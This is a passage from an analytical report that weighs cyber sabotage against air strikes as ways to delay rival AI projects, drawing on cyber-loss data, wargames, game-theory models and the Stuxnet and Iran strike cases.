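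Johansmeyer (2023), in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, argues that the gap arises because victims can undo a hack more easily than a missile strike. He admits that the two cases are not fully comparable. DarkSide helped restore the systems after receiving a ransom, whereas a state trying to cripple a rival would have no such motive to help. Enemy occupation also kept repair crews away from Syvash, so the missile alone does not account for the nine months.

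The choice of cases matters a great deal. Comparing NotPetya with one wind farm, for example, would make hacking look much more destructive than missiles. NotPetya caused $10 billion in economic losses, while damage to the wind farms might cost insurers $800 million, according to the same paper. Economic costs and insured losses are different measures, but the gap is too large for that to change which is greater.

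Johansmeyer's later study, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), adds up the losses from every "cyber catastrophe" since 1998 instead of relying on two cases. He defines a cyber catastrophe as an event with many victims and losses of more than $800 million in today's money. The total is about $350 billion, adjusted for inflation, while natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. Physical damage in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came to about $100 billion. Annual losses from cyber catastrophes have reached that level only once, more than two decades ago.

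These totals suggest that a cyberattack is unlikely to ruin a whole economy, though Johansmeyer says the estimates for the early years are debatable. They are less useful for judging sabotage of a single AI project, because his definition excludes attacks with one main victim, however costly, such as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer also has a stake in the question, since he now works as a reinsurance broker and his research argues that exaggerated fears of cyberwar keep money out of cyber insurance.

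### Four readings of a low-damage record

These studies all suggest that cyberattacks seldom do severe damage, but they do not establish why, and forecasts depend on the reason. EuRepoC's *One Year of Hostilities in Ukraine* describes a long debate over whether defenders stopped Russia's attacks or Russia was unable or unwilling to make more. Another possibility is that the worst attacks never became public.

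If states have been unable to do more damage, future attacks will probably do limited damage too, unless hackers' skills or tools improve. Kostyuk and Gartzke observe that Russia's attacks before the invasion did modest damage and looked rushed or badly planned. But a state can have skilled hackers and use them poorly, so the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) advises governments to distinguish Russia's capabilities from how well it used them in the war. A better-organised state might do more damage with similar tools.

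If states have held back, as Healey suspects, their past attacks are weak evidence of what they would do in a more desperate situation. They can have practical reasons for restraint besides the wish to keep spying. Russian troops, for example, used Ukraine's commercial networks for their own communications. Kostyuk and Dainotti found that internet disruption during the war was more likely during mobile offensives. When the front was static, both sides had more reason to keep the internet running. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that attackers may also hold back to avoid giving away a surprise attack. Hamas launched its first cyberattacks 12 minutes after its assault on Israel began in October 2023.

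Kostyuk and Gartzke add a reason to doubt that Russia was saving its best cyberattacks for later in the war. The attacks would have been most useful in the first weeks, when its army was suffering heavy losses. CSIS leaves open the possibility that Russia kept its best malware for a war with the West. Such claims are difficult to test because, as Levite notes, there is only fragmentary evidence of what each side expected its hackers to achieve.

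Severe attacks may already have happened and been kept secret. CSIS assumes that the operations researchers know about are representative of the ones they don't, which is more plausible for some attacks than for others. Nobody can hide a blackout in a large city, though its cause may stay secret. But a company whose AI model turned out badly might blame its own engineers, or suspect sabotage and not want investors to know. Public data could therefore be fairly reliable about power cuts but much less reliable about the quiet sabotage that MAIM's supporters have in mind.

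If good defence explains the record, the same attackers could do much more harm to a weaker target, as Slayton's account also implies. CSIS takes this explanation seriously because Ukraine received foreign help. Kostyuk and Gartzke are more doubtful, and think the attacks that became public reflect Russia's lack of preparation or interest more than Ukraine's skill.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. To tell which are true, researchers would need to know about attacks that defenders blocked, attacks that leaders cancelled, and sabotage that victims mistook for accidents. Datasets that rely on public reports miss most of these.

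### What 300 operations without a severe attack would prove

Suppose a dataset contains 300 cyber operations, and none did severe damage. The true chance that an operation does severe damage could still be above zero, because 300 in a row without it might be luck.

If each operation has a chance p of doing severe damage, the chance that none of the 300 does is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.00994, or about 1 per cent. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives exactly 1 per cent.

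The bound of 1 per cent holds only if the 300 operations resemble the attack in question. Suppose that 270 of them were spying or attempts to block websites, and only 30 were serious attempts to break something. The 270 could hardly have caused severe damage, so they are not evidence of how likely a serious attempt is to succeed. With only the 30 serious attempts, the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. If only five of those were long-prepared operations by a leading cyber power, the bound for that kind of attack is about 45 per cent.

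The calculation also assumes that researchers would have heard about any severe attack. If half of all severe attacks stayed secret, the bound from the full 300 would roughly double, to 2 per cent. A state may also try more than once, and even at a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because hackers and defenders both learn from each one.

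The past cases most like an attack on a leading AI project are operations in which a capable state spent years preparing to sabotage one closely guarded site. Very few of these are public, and the best known, Stuxnet, broke equipment. A record this short, with a success in it, cannot support an upper bound anywhere near 1 per cent on how often such attacks succeed.

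## Wargames, survey experiments and game models

Few past operations resemble an attack on a leading AI project, so some researchers have turned to invented crises. In a wargame, people play the leaders of rival states and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. In a survey experiment, researchers tell randomly chosen groups slightly different stories, such as a blackout caused by hackers or by bombs, and compare the responses each group supports. In a game model, which has no human players, researchers assign a value to each outcome and calculate what each state would do if it always chose the best option for itself.

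Wargames, survey experiments and game models can explore situations that have never occurred, including a race to superintelligence. But they reveal very little about the physical effects of a cyberattack, because their designers have to choose those effects. If the designers of a wargame decide that a hack can close a port for four days, researchers can learn only how the players react.

### How players use cyberattacks

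Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied a series of games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Each involved 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider reports that players used cyber operations very consistently, even though the games differed in their adversary, the intensity of the crisis and who played. In most games, players launched offensive cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun.

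MAIM's escalation ladder has the opposite order, with hacking first and missiles later. The games suggest that experienced people do not automatically see hacking as the safe first step, though officials in a military crisis may behave differently from officials who want to slow down a laboratory without starting a war.

*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) used wargames to examine whether cyber operations substitute for other means, giving similar effects at less risk, or complement them. Players often used cyber operations, but the operations were rarely dramatic.

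*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players that the same researchers ran more like an experiment. Teams acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers told some teams that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hackers, and gave some teams a secret way to hack the enemy's system. They compared teams that had both the vulnerability and the hack, only one, or neither to test three hypotheses: that uncertainty about technology leads states to strike first, that uncertainty makes them hold back, and that certainty leads them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

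Teams that feared being hacked showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues found overconfidence more dangerous, because teams that trusted their secret access planned bolder attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate their nuclear weapons or let commanders launch them without further orders, which raises the risk of an accident.

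The first result is mildly reassuring for MAIM, because a state that suspects hackers are inside its AI project might not lash out. The second is more worrying, because a government with a promising way into a rival's data centre could take risks it would otherwise avoid, even though the Defense Science Board warned that nobody can count on cyber weapons to work.

One large game does not settle how hacking affects nuclear stability. In a later review, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still describes the competing accounts as "rife with contradictory suppositions".

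### How people respond to being hacked

Players also react less strongly to cyberattacks than to bombs. In an interview with The Record, wargames director Jackie Schneider says that hacking a power grid or wiping military computers produces a completely different response than a physical attack does. She calls this one of the most interesting puzzles in her field.

Surveys of the public give similar results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on a set of games and a survey experiment with 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 52 per cent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent chose offensive action. In the games, players representing the Chinese government preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby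 other governments.

These results do not show whether people are calm because the attack is a hack or because hacks usually do less harm. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider separated the two in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) by giving Americans scenarios in which the means of attack varied but the effects were comparable. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged it to be as serious as a physical attack. This suggests that there is a "firebreak" between hacking and bombing, meaning a line between types of conflict that people are reluctant to cross.

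This tolerance has limits. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das varied the consequences of a cyberattack and how firmly American politicians agreed on who was responsible. Support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher if the attack killed Americans than if it only did economic damage. Bipartisan agreement about the culprit had a smaller effect but raised support for a wider range of responses. The public might tolerate an attack that stopped a data centre's cooling, since it would probably kill nobody, but could react very differently to one that cut off a power station supplying both the data centre and a hospital.

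Leaders may not follow the public, and it is unclear how they would react to a cyberattack that killed people. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson put American policymakers through a simulated attack of this kind and concluded that the policymakers had "no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict". If American officials could not predict their own response, a foreign government planning sabotage would struggle to predict it too.

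Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that researchers should ask how cyber capabilities cause escalation under particular conditions, not just whether they do. In relatively calm times, hacking can ease tensions by giving leaders an option short of force. When war already looks likely, the same operations can make it more likely, because each side has reason to strike before it loses the advantage of surprise. If survey respondents favor restraint after an isolated attack, that may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen just before a breakthrough in AI.

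All of this evidence comes from people who knew that nothing real was at stake. Designers of wargames about hacking also may not know what cyber weapons can do, which makes their scenarios less realistic and their data harder to use. *Pathologies of obfuscation* (Kollars and Schechter, 2021) attributes this partly to knowledge about the weapons being split among people who cannot freely share it. Results can also depend on the method. A survey experiment suggested that having low-yield nuclear weapons made escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in a wargame.

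### Exercises with AI rivals

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a wargame about a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent called Red Kraken. The agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing to hack the American transport networks needed to send help.

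Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI or the information it relies on, such as logistics software and sensor data. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The Americans first spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans then protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again and also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with the military. In the last move, it targeted undefended AI logistics tools and tried to corrupt the data used to plan shipments.

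CSIS stresses that Red Kraken aimed more to gain time than to do permanent damage. A few days' delay could be valuable because China was moving against Taiwan at the time. This fits Gartzke's argument that hacking helps most when armed forces can exploit the confusion. A rival AI developer would gain much less from a delay of three to five days unless it was about to finish first.

The exercise is better evidence about where an adaptive attacker would look for weaknesses than about how much damage the attacker could do. Under the token rule, putting enough effort into a target guaranteed success, but real hackers can work on a target for months and fail. It was also a single game, and an agent trained on past Chinese operations will tend to produce similar ones.

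David Abecassis of MIRI has watched players sabotage AI projects in two tabletop games about the race to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that his sample is limited.

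If real projects proved as resilient, MAIM would be a weak deterrent. But the people running those games had to decide how much damage each act of sabotage did. If they assumed that developers could restart from a checkpoint within days, the projects were bound to survive. His report is useful mainly for showing that, under that assumption, players accept the losses and carry on.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises present participants with an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of how AI is developing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how a simulated National Security Advisor leads the participants through what the crisis means and how the government should respond. The exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they start after the crisis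 has begun, so they cannot show whether a threat would have prevented it.

"Day after" exercises can also make disasters seem more likely than they are. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack that they expect within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that American debates on cybersecurity have taken such a catastrophe for granted for thirty years and treated the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

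### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race between the United States and China mathematically. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the states end up sabotaging each other.

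An example with invented numbers shows why. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore sabotage and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This is an equilibrium, because neither state can do better by changing its policy alone.

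The result depends on sabotage working. Suppose each state starts with a payoff of 3, and sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 because of the effort and the risk of retaliation. If it works, the victim loses 2 and the attacker gains 2 from the rival's delay. The table above assumes it always works. If it works with probability p, sabotage changes the attacker's average payoff by 2p − 1, whatever the other state does, so the attacker gains only if p is more than one half. At p = 0.25, each attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 on average, and both states do best by leaving each other alone.

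Cyberattacks complicate this because they may be cheap as well as unreliable. If an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.1, it is worth trying whenever p is above 0.05. With p = 0.1, both states still sabotage each other, but each ends up with 2.9 instead of 3. They would hack each other constantly and barely slow down, much like the players Abecassis watched.

In this equilibrium of Root's opening game, both states carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it. Even when sabotage works well, the result is not the deterrence that MAIM's supporters want.

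Root then adds complications, three of which make the competition worse: the possibility that AGI will yield "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. The effect of repetition is somewhat surprising, since it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayals. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root also counts the dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

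An earlier RAND study models a different choice, between racing towards AGI and slowing down, so its result does not depend on whether either side can sabotage the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each state would prefer to hold back if it was confident that the other would too. They reason that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, which a state that puts survival first would not want to run. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

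The disagreement is mostly about the payoffs in the table. A state will race even when its rival holds back if winning is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, but not if the risk of catastrophe lowers the value of winning to 2. Game theory cannot establish which value is right, or how often a cyberattack on an AI project would succeed.

### The drawback of a mild weapon

The surveys and wargames suggest that a leader would have less reason to fear starting a war by hacking a rival than by bombing it. Americans also prefer cyberattacks to conventional strikes when asked what their own country should use, even if expected casualties and effectiveness are the same. This makes a threat to hack easier to believe. But a commentary in War on the Rocks points out that because cyber operations are generally less destructive, they can seem easier to endure as well as easier to use.

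A government deciding whether to start an AI project has to consider both how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of an air strike that would set the project back two years, and an 80 per cent chance of a cyberattack that would set it back two months. The expected delay is 2.4 months from the air strike and 1.6 months from the cyberattack, so the air strike is the greater threat despite being less likely. If the cyberattack could cause a four-month delay, its expected delay would rise to 3.2 months, making it the greater threat.

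Kreps and Schneider's experiment leaves open a way around this difficulty. Respondents were more restrained in responding to cyberattacks than to other attacks even when they thought the harm was as great, so their restraint does not come only from a belief that cyberattacks do little harm. A cyberattack that could wreck an AI project might therefore still provoke less retaliation than a missile, and the threat of it would deter by denial even if the public reacted calmly. It would be ideal for a saboteur, provided that hackers could build such a weapon and the rival believed they had.

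## Cyber sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

The attacks on Iran's uranium enrichment programme are the closest precedent for what MAIM proposes. Foreign governments saw a closely guarded technology project as a grave danger and attacked it, first with malware, then with explosives, and eventually with bombers.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Iran does this with centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Stuxnet targeted the main enrichment plant at Natanz, which held thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, an old design that often broke even without sabotage.

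### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

Journalists and researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it. Chris Morton's history in *A Fierce Domain* calls Stuxnet the centrepiece of a wider American campaign called Olympic Games. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the planning began in 2006. An early version was active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013). The best-documented damage came two years later.

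The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, because Stuxnet acted only where it found particular controllers connected to enough motor drives of particular makes. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited Natanz, did not know which drives Iran used there. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like Iran's. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an insider recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information and helped get Stuxnet into the plant.

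The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to arrive on something like a USB stick. Staff may have carried it in without knowing.

Once there, it drove the centrifuges too fast for a few minutes, then left them alone for weeks before slowing them down. It also switched off the operators' alarms. The early version closed valves instead, and took over the monitoring system so that nothing looked wrong. Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed the code, concluded that the attackers had designed it to work slowly, not in "one simultaneous big bang".

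Slow damage is easy to mistake for bad engineering, particularly in machines that already break often. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models this mistake as a separate benefit of hidden sabotage, because a state that does not know it is under attack may decide that its project is less likely to succeed than it thought, and give up. MAIM's supporters hope for something similar when they suggest quietly spoiling a training run, but Iran did not give up its nuclear programme.

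### What Stuxnet broke, and how it came to light

In November 2009, IAEA inspectors counted 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz. Over the next few months, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or roughly one in nine. Officials close to the agency said up to 10 per cent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a normal year, or about 870 machines. Iran therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would normally lose in a year.

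The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge breakage is a strong inference. Albright and colleagues found that the code contained the IR-1 centrifuge's normal operating speed and a top speed close to the limit of what its rotor could withstand. They could not confirm that Natanz had the drives that the code targeted, and they said badly made parts might explain some of the breakage. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

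Stuxnet's makers had it copy itself between ordinary computers to improve the odds of reaching a USB stick bound for Natanz. It spread far beyond the plant, which helped to expose it, and a Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010. By that September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, most in Iran. Researchers know of no physical damage outside the plant, because the code checked for its target equipment before doing anything harmful.

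The attack partly fits Maschmeyer's trilemma. It was precise and fairly intense, but it took years, and the attackers lost control of where the code spread, though they controlled the damage much better.

### How much time Iran lost

Sanger reported that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Inspection records suggest a much smaller effect. Output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when many of the centrifuges seem to have broken. Daily Alert, a news digest, summarised IAEA records showing that hundreds of new machines arrived to replace the lost ones, despite sanctions on nuclear equipment.

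However, Natanz still showed signs of trouble in August 2010. One section of the plant had fewer centrifuges running than the previous November, and the plant was using more uranium gas for each kilogram it produced. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, Albright and colleagues wrote in February 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of spare centrifuges.

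Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) is the most sceptical account. It calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have helped Iran, which became more careful about protecting its plants.

The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, but we can't tell from these figures how much faster the stock would have grown without it. Some of the disagreement also comes from measuring different things, since an attack can delay the installation of new centrifuges by a year while the existing ones produce as much as before.

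### Jon Lindsay's case for the limits of cyberattacks

Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that the facts contradict the many commentators who treated Stuxnet as the start of an age in which weak states could cripple strong ones cheaply.

Stuxnet was an expensive attack by two rich states with large intelligence agencies on a weaker one. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange between Lindsay and Lucas Kello, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet but left out the cost of the expertise and infrastructure that the agencies already had. Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords and publicly known flaws that had not been fixed. After Stuxnet was discovered, security researchers around the world gave Iran's engineers free analysis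 and repairs.

Lindsay also argues that the need for secrecy limited how much damage the attack could do. The code could remain in the plant only while the operators suspected nothing, so it had to break centrifuges at a rate they might blame on poor workmanship. A more violent version might have wrecked far more machines at once, but the attackers would probably have had only one chance. This trade-off is a serious drawback for a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project quickly, though it matters less if one large attack would be enough.

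His third point is that hacking appeals most to states when deterrence is working. The attackers wanted to slow Iran's programme without starting a war, and their fear of war also led them to keep the sabotage limited and deniable. On this view, hacking depends on the threat of force and does not replace it. The evidence for this point is weaker, because one case cannot show what governments would do when war seems unavoidable.

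According to the Hertie School, Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as "one thread" in two decades of covert campaigns. If so, its effect is even harder to separate from the effects of sanctions, assassinations and ordinary sabotage.

### Explosions at Natanz

In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials blamed sabotage and admitted that it could slow production. They then announced that a replacement would be built inside a nearby mountain, since the sabotage had given Iran a reason to build somewhere harder to bomb. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported new alarm about that area, known as Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

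In April 2021, Iran's Natanz nuclear plant lost power. Israeli media first reported a cyberattack, but intelligence officials later told the *New York Times* that explosives had destroyed the plant's protected power supply. They estimated that restoring production would take at least nine months. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that a power cut can do so much harm because centrifuges have to slow down gradually. If the main and backup power fail together, the rotors can shake themselves to pieces.

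An Iranian politician said the sabotage had damaged or destroyed several thousand centrifuges, which would be well above Stuxnet's total. Yet within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. This was much closer to weapons grade than before, and it was the kind of advance that most worried Iran's enemies.

The machines' sensitivity to power loss mattered more than the method of attack. Hackers might in principle have achieved the same result by cutting the main and backup supplies together, but they would also have had to defeat any independent safety equipment.

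### The air strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. American missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the loss of electricity alone had probably severely damaged or destroyed the roughly 15,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

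Estimates of the delay varied widely. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the setback at a few months. The CIA's director then said several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months.

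Several of these estimates could be true at once. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges takes much longer than running a few hundred in a hidden hall, which may be all Iran needs for a bomb. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. Experts believe most of it survived. It is stored in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), and American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the uranium stored at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

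The United States and Israel hit Iranian nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The agency had little new information because Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, so the unchanged assessment does not show that the new strikes did little damage.

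In August 2026, Ynet reported that officials and nuclear experts thought the strikes had slowed the programme significantly without eliminating it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said "the capability is largely still there". Ynet's Hebrew edition (2026) reported an expert view that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year.

Bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By contrast, inspectors kept visiting Natanz throughout the Stuxnet attack, so outsiders know roughly how many centrifuges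 it broke.

Force also did not make the Iranian government more willing to give way. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that in July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position.

### Whether hackers made North Korea's missiles fail

In March 2017, the *New York Times* reported that in 2014 President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many launches failed in the following years, including seven of the eight tests of the Musudan, a medium-range missile, in 2016. If American hackers caused those failures, they repeatedly sabotaged a closely guarded military project, which would be a more impressive achievement than Stuxnet.

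The failures alone are weak evidence of hacking, because new missiles often fail. If a missile like the Musudan normally failed half the time, the chance of at least seven failures in eight tests would be about 3.5 per cent, which would look suspicious. But if poor engineering made each test 75 per cent likely to fail, the chance would be about 37 per cent, and hacking would not be needed to explain the result. The missile expert Jeffrey Lewis was among those who doubted that hacking was responsible, and the *New York Times* itself acknowledged that manufacturing errors and incompetence could be to blame.

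In July 2017, North Korea successfully tested a missile with intercontinental range that used a different engine from the Musudan's. If the Musudan was sabotaged, the sabotage may have delayed this more dangerous weapon but did not prevent it.

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme at about the same time as the attack on Iran. The attempt reportedly failed because the attackers could not reach the core machines in such an isolated country. If this is right, even the makers of Stuxnet could not easily repeat the attack on another target.

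### Code and bombs compared

The table applies the seven requirements for replacing a missile to Stuxnet and to the air strikes.

| Requirement | Stuxnet | Air strikes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the chosen target | Yes, despite the lack of an internet connection | Yes for the known plants, but one plant's location remains unclear |
| Does severe damage | Moderate: about 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges | Severe: main enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged, but most of the uranium probably intact |
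| Spares others | Mostly: about 100,000 infected computers, no known physical damage elsewhere | No: part of wider air campaigns that killed civilians |
| Arrives when needed | No: years of preparation, then gradual damage | Yes, once planners had prepared |
| Has lasting effects | Doubtful: estimates range from almost no delay to two years | Probably longer: early estimates for 2025 ranged from months to years |
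| Is repeatable | Only until its discovery | Yes, but each round used up weapons and risked a wider war |
| Is believed beforehand | No, because it depended on secrecy | Yes, but Iran kept enriching despite years of threats |

Stuxnet was clearly better than the air strikes only in harming bystanders less. Bahrami and colleagues note that its makers did not need any particular centrifuge to break on a particular day, so they may not have minded their poor control over timing. Timing would matter a great deal to a state trying to stop an AI project just before a breakthrough.

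Neither Stuxnet nor the air strikes were a clean test of deterrence. The attackers never warned Iran about Stuxnet, so fear of it could not have deterred Iran. Threats of bombing failed to stop enrichment, but they may have helped persuade Iran not to build a bomb in the years before the strikes.

### Two opposite lessons from Iran

Supporters of MAIM can reasonably cite Stuxnet as proof of their main point. Hackers got into one of the most closely guarded plants in the world, stayed hidden for a long time and broke machinery without killing anyone.

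It is less clear how often they can do it. The attackers had years, a large budget and probably an insider, and the defenders were careless and had never heard of such an attack. Since 2010, every operator of an important plant has had the chance to learn from Iran's mistakes. The public also knows much more about this success than about failed attempts, such as the one reported in North Korea.

A critic of MAIM can draw the opposite lesson, that neither cyberattacks nor bombs ended the programme. Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet, enriched to a higher level after the 2021 explosion, and still had most of its uranium after two bombing campaigns. For similar reasons, MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project, and argues that delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance.

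This is a demanding standard, because a delay can be useful if something else happens in the meantime. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. That removed about 13 times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet had broken. Sabotage may have provided some of the time for those talks, although economic sanctions probably did more to persuade Iran to negotiate. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran's programme grew again.

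The second lesson is better supported because it draws on repeated attacks by several methods over more than 15 years. But Iran was determined to carry on. A state that was less committed, or that lost its lead during a short delay, might respond differently.

### How AI projects differ from centrifuge plants

Centrifuges are unusually easy to break with code. They spin close to the speed at which they fall apart, so an attacker who controls the motors can destroy them. Computer chips have no comparable moving part. MIRI adds that an AI developer's hardware may be spread over several sites, with different equipment and different operators. Staff who noticed an attack could stop it from reaching most of the machines by turning off the power. Even at Natanz, where thousands of similar centrifuges stood in one place, Stuxnet broke only about a ninth of them.

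An AI project is also easier to duplicate than a nuclear programme. Iran could hide its most valuable product, a few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, but it could not copy it. A developer can copy a trained model to another building in hours or days, and its researchers keep what they have learned even if they lose the hardware.

Other differences favour the attacker. Data centres are large, and most stand above ground, while Fordo is deep inside a mountain. Many data centres also need network connections, which Natanz operated without. An AI developer may also be in a close race, so losing three months could hurt it more than losing a year hurt Iran, which had been working on enrichment for decades.

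But a short race also gives hackers less time to prepare, and a saboteur might not know whether an attack had worked. IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz and published how many were running, but no equivalent body counts the chips in American and Chinese data centres. The United States and China would also be much more evenly matched than Iran and its attackers were. Iran had limited options for retaliation, but either the United States or China could respond by sabotaging the other's AI projects.

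## What attacks on data centres and training runs can destroy

An AI project uses both equipment that is slow to replace, such as chips and power transformers, and files that staff can copy in minutes. How long a saboteur can delay the developer depends mainly on which of these the attack reaches and whether a spare or a copy exists elsewhere.

### The parts of an AI project

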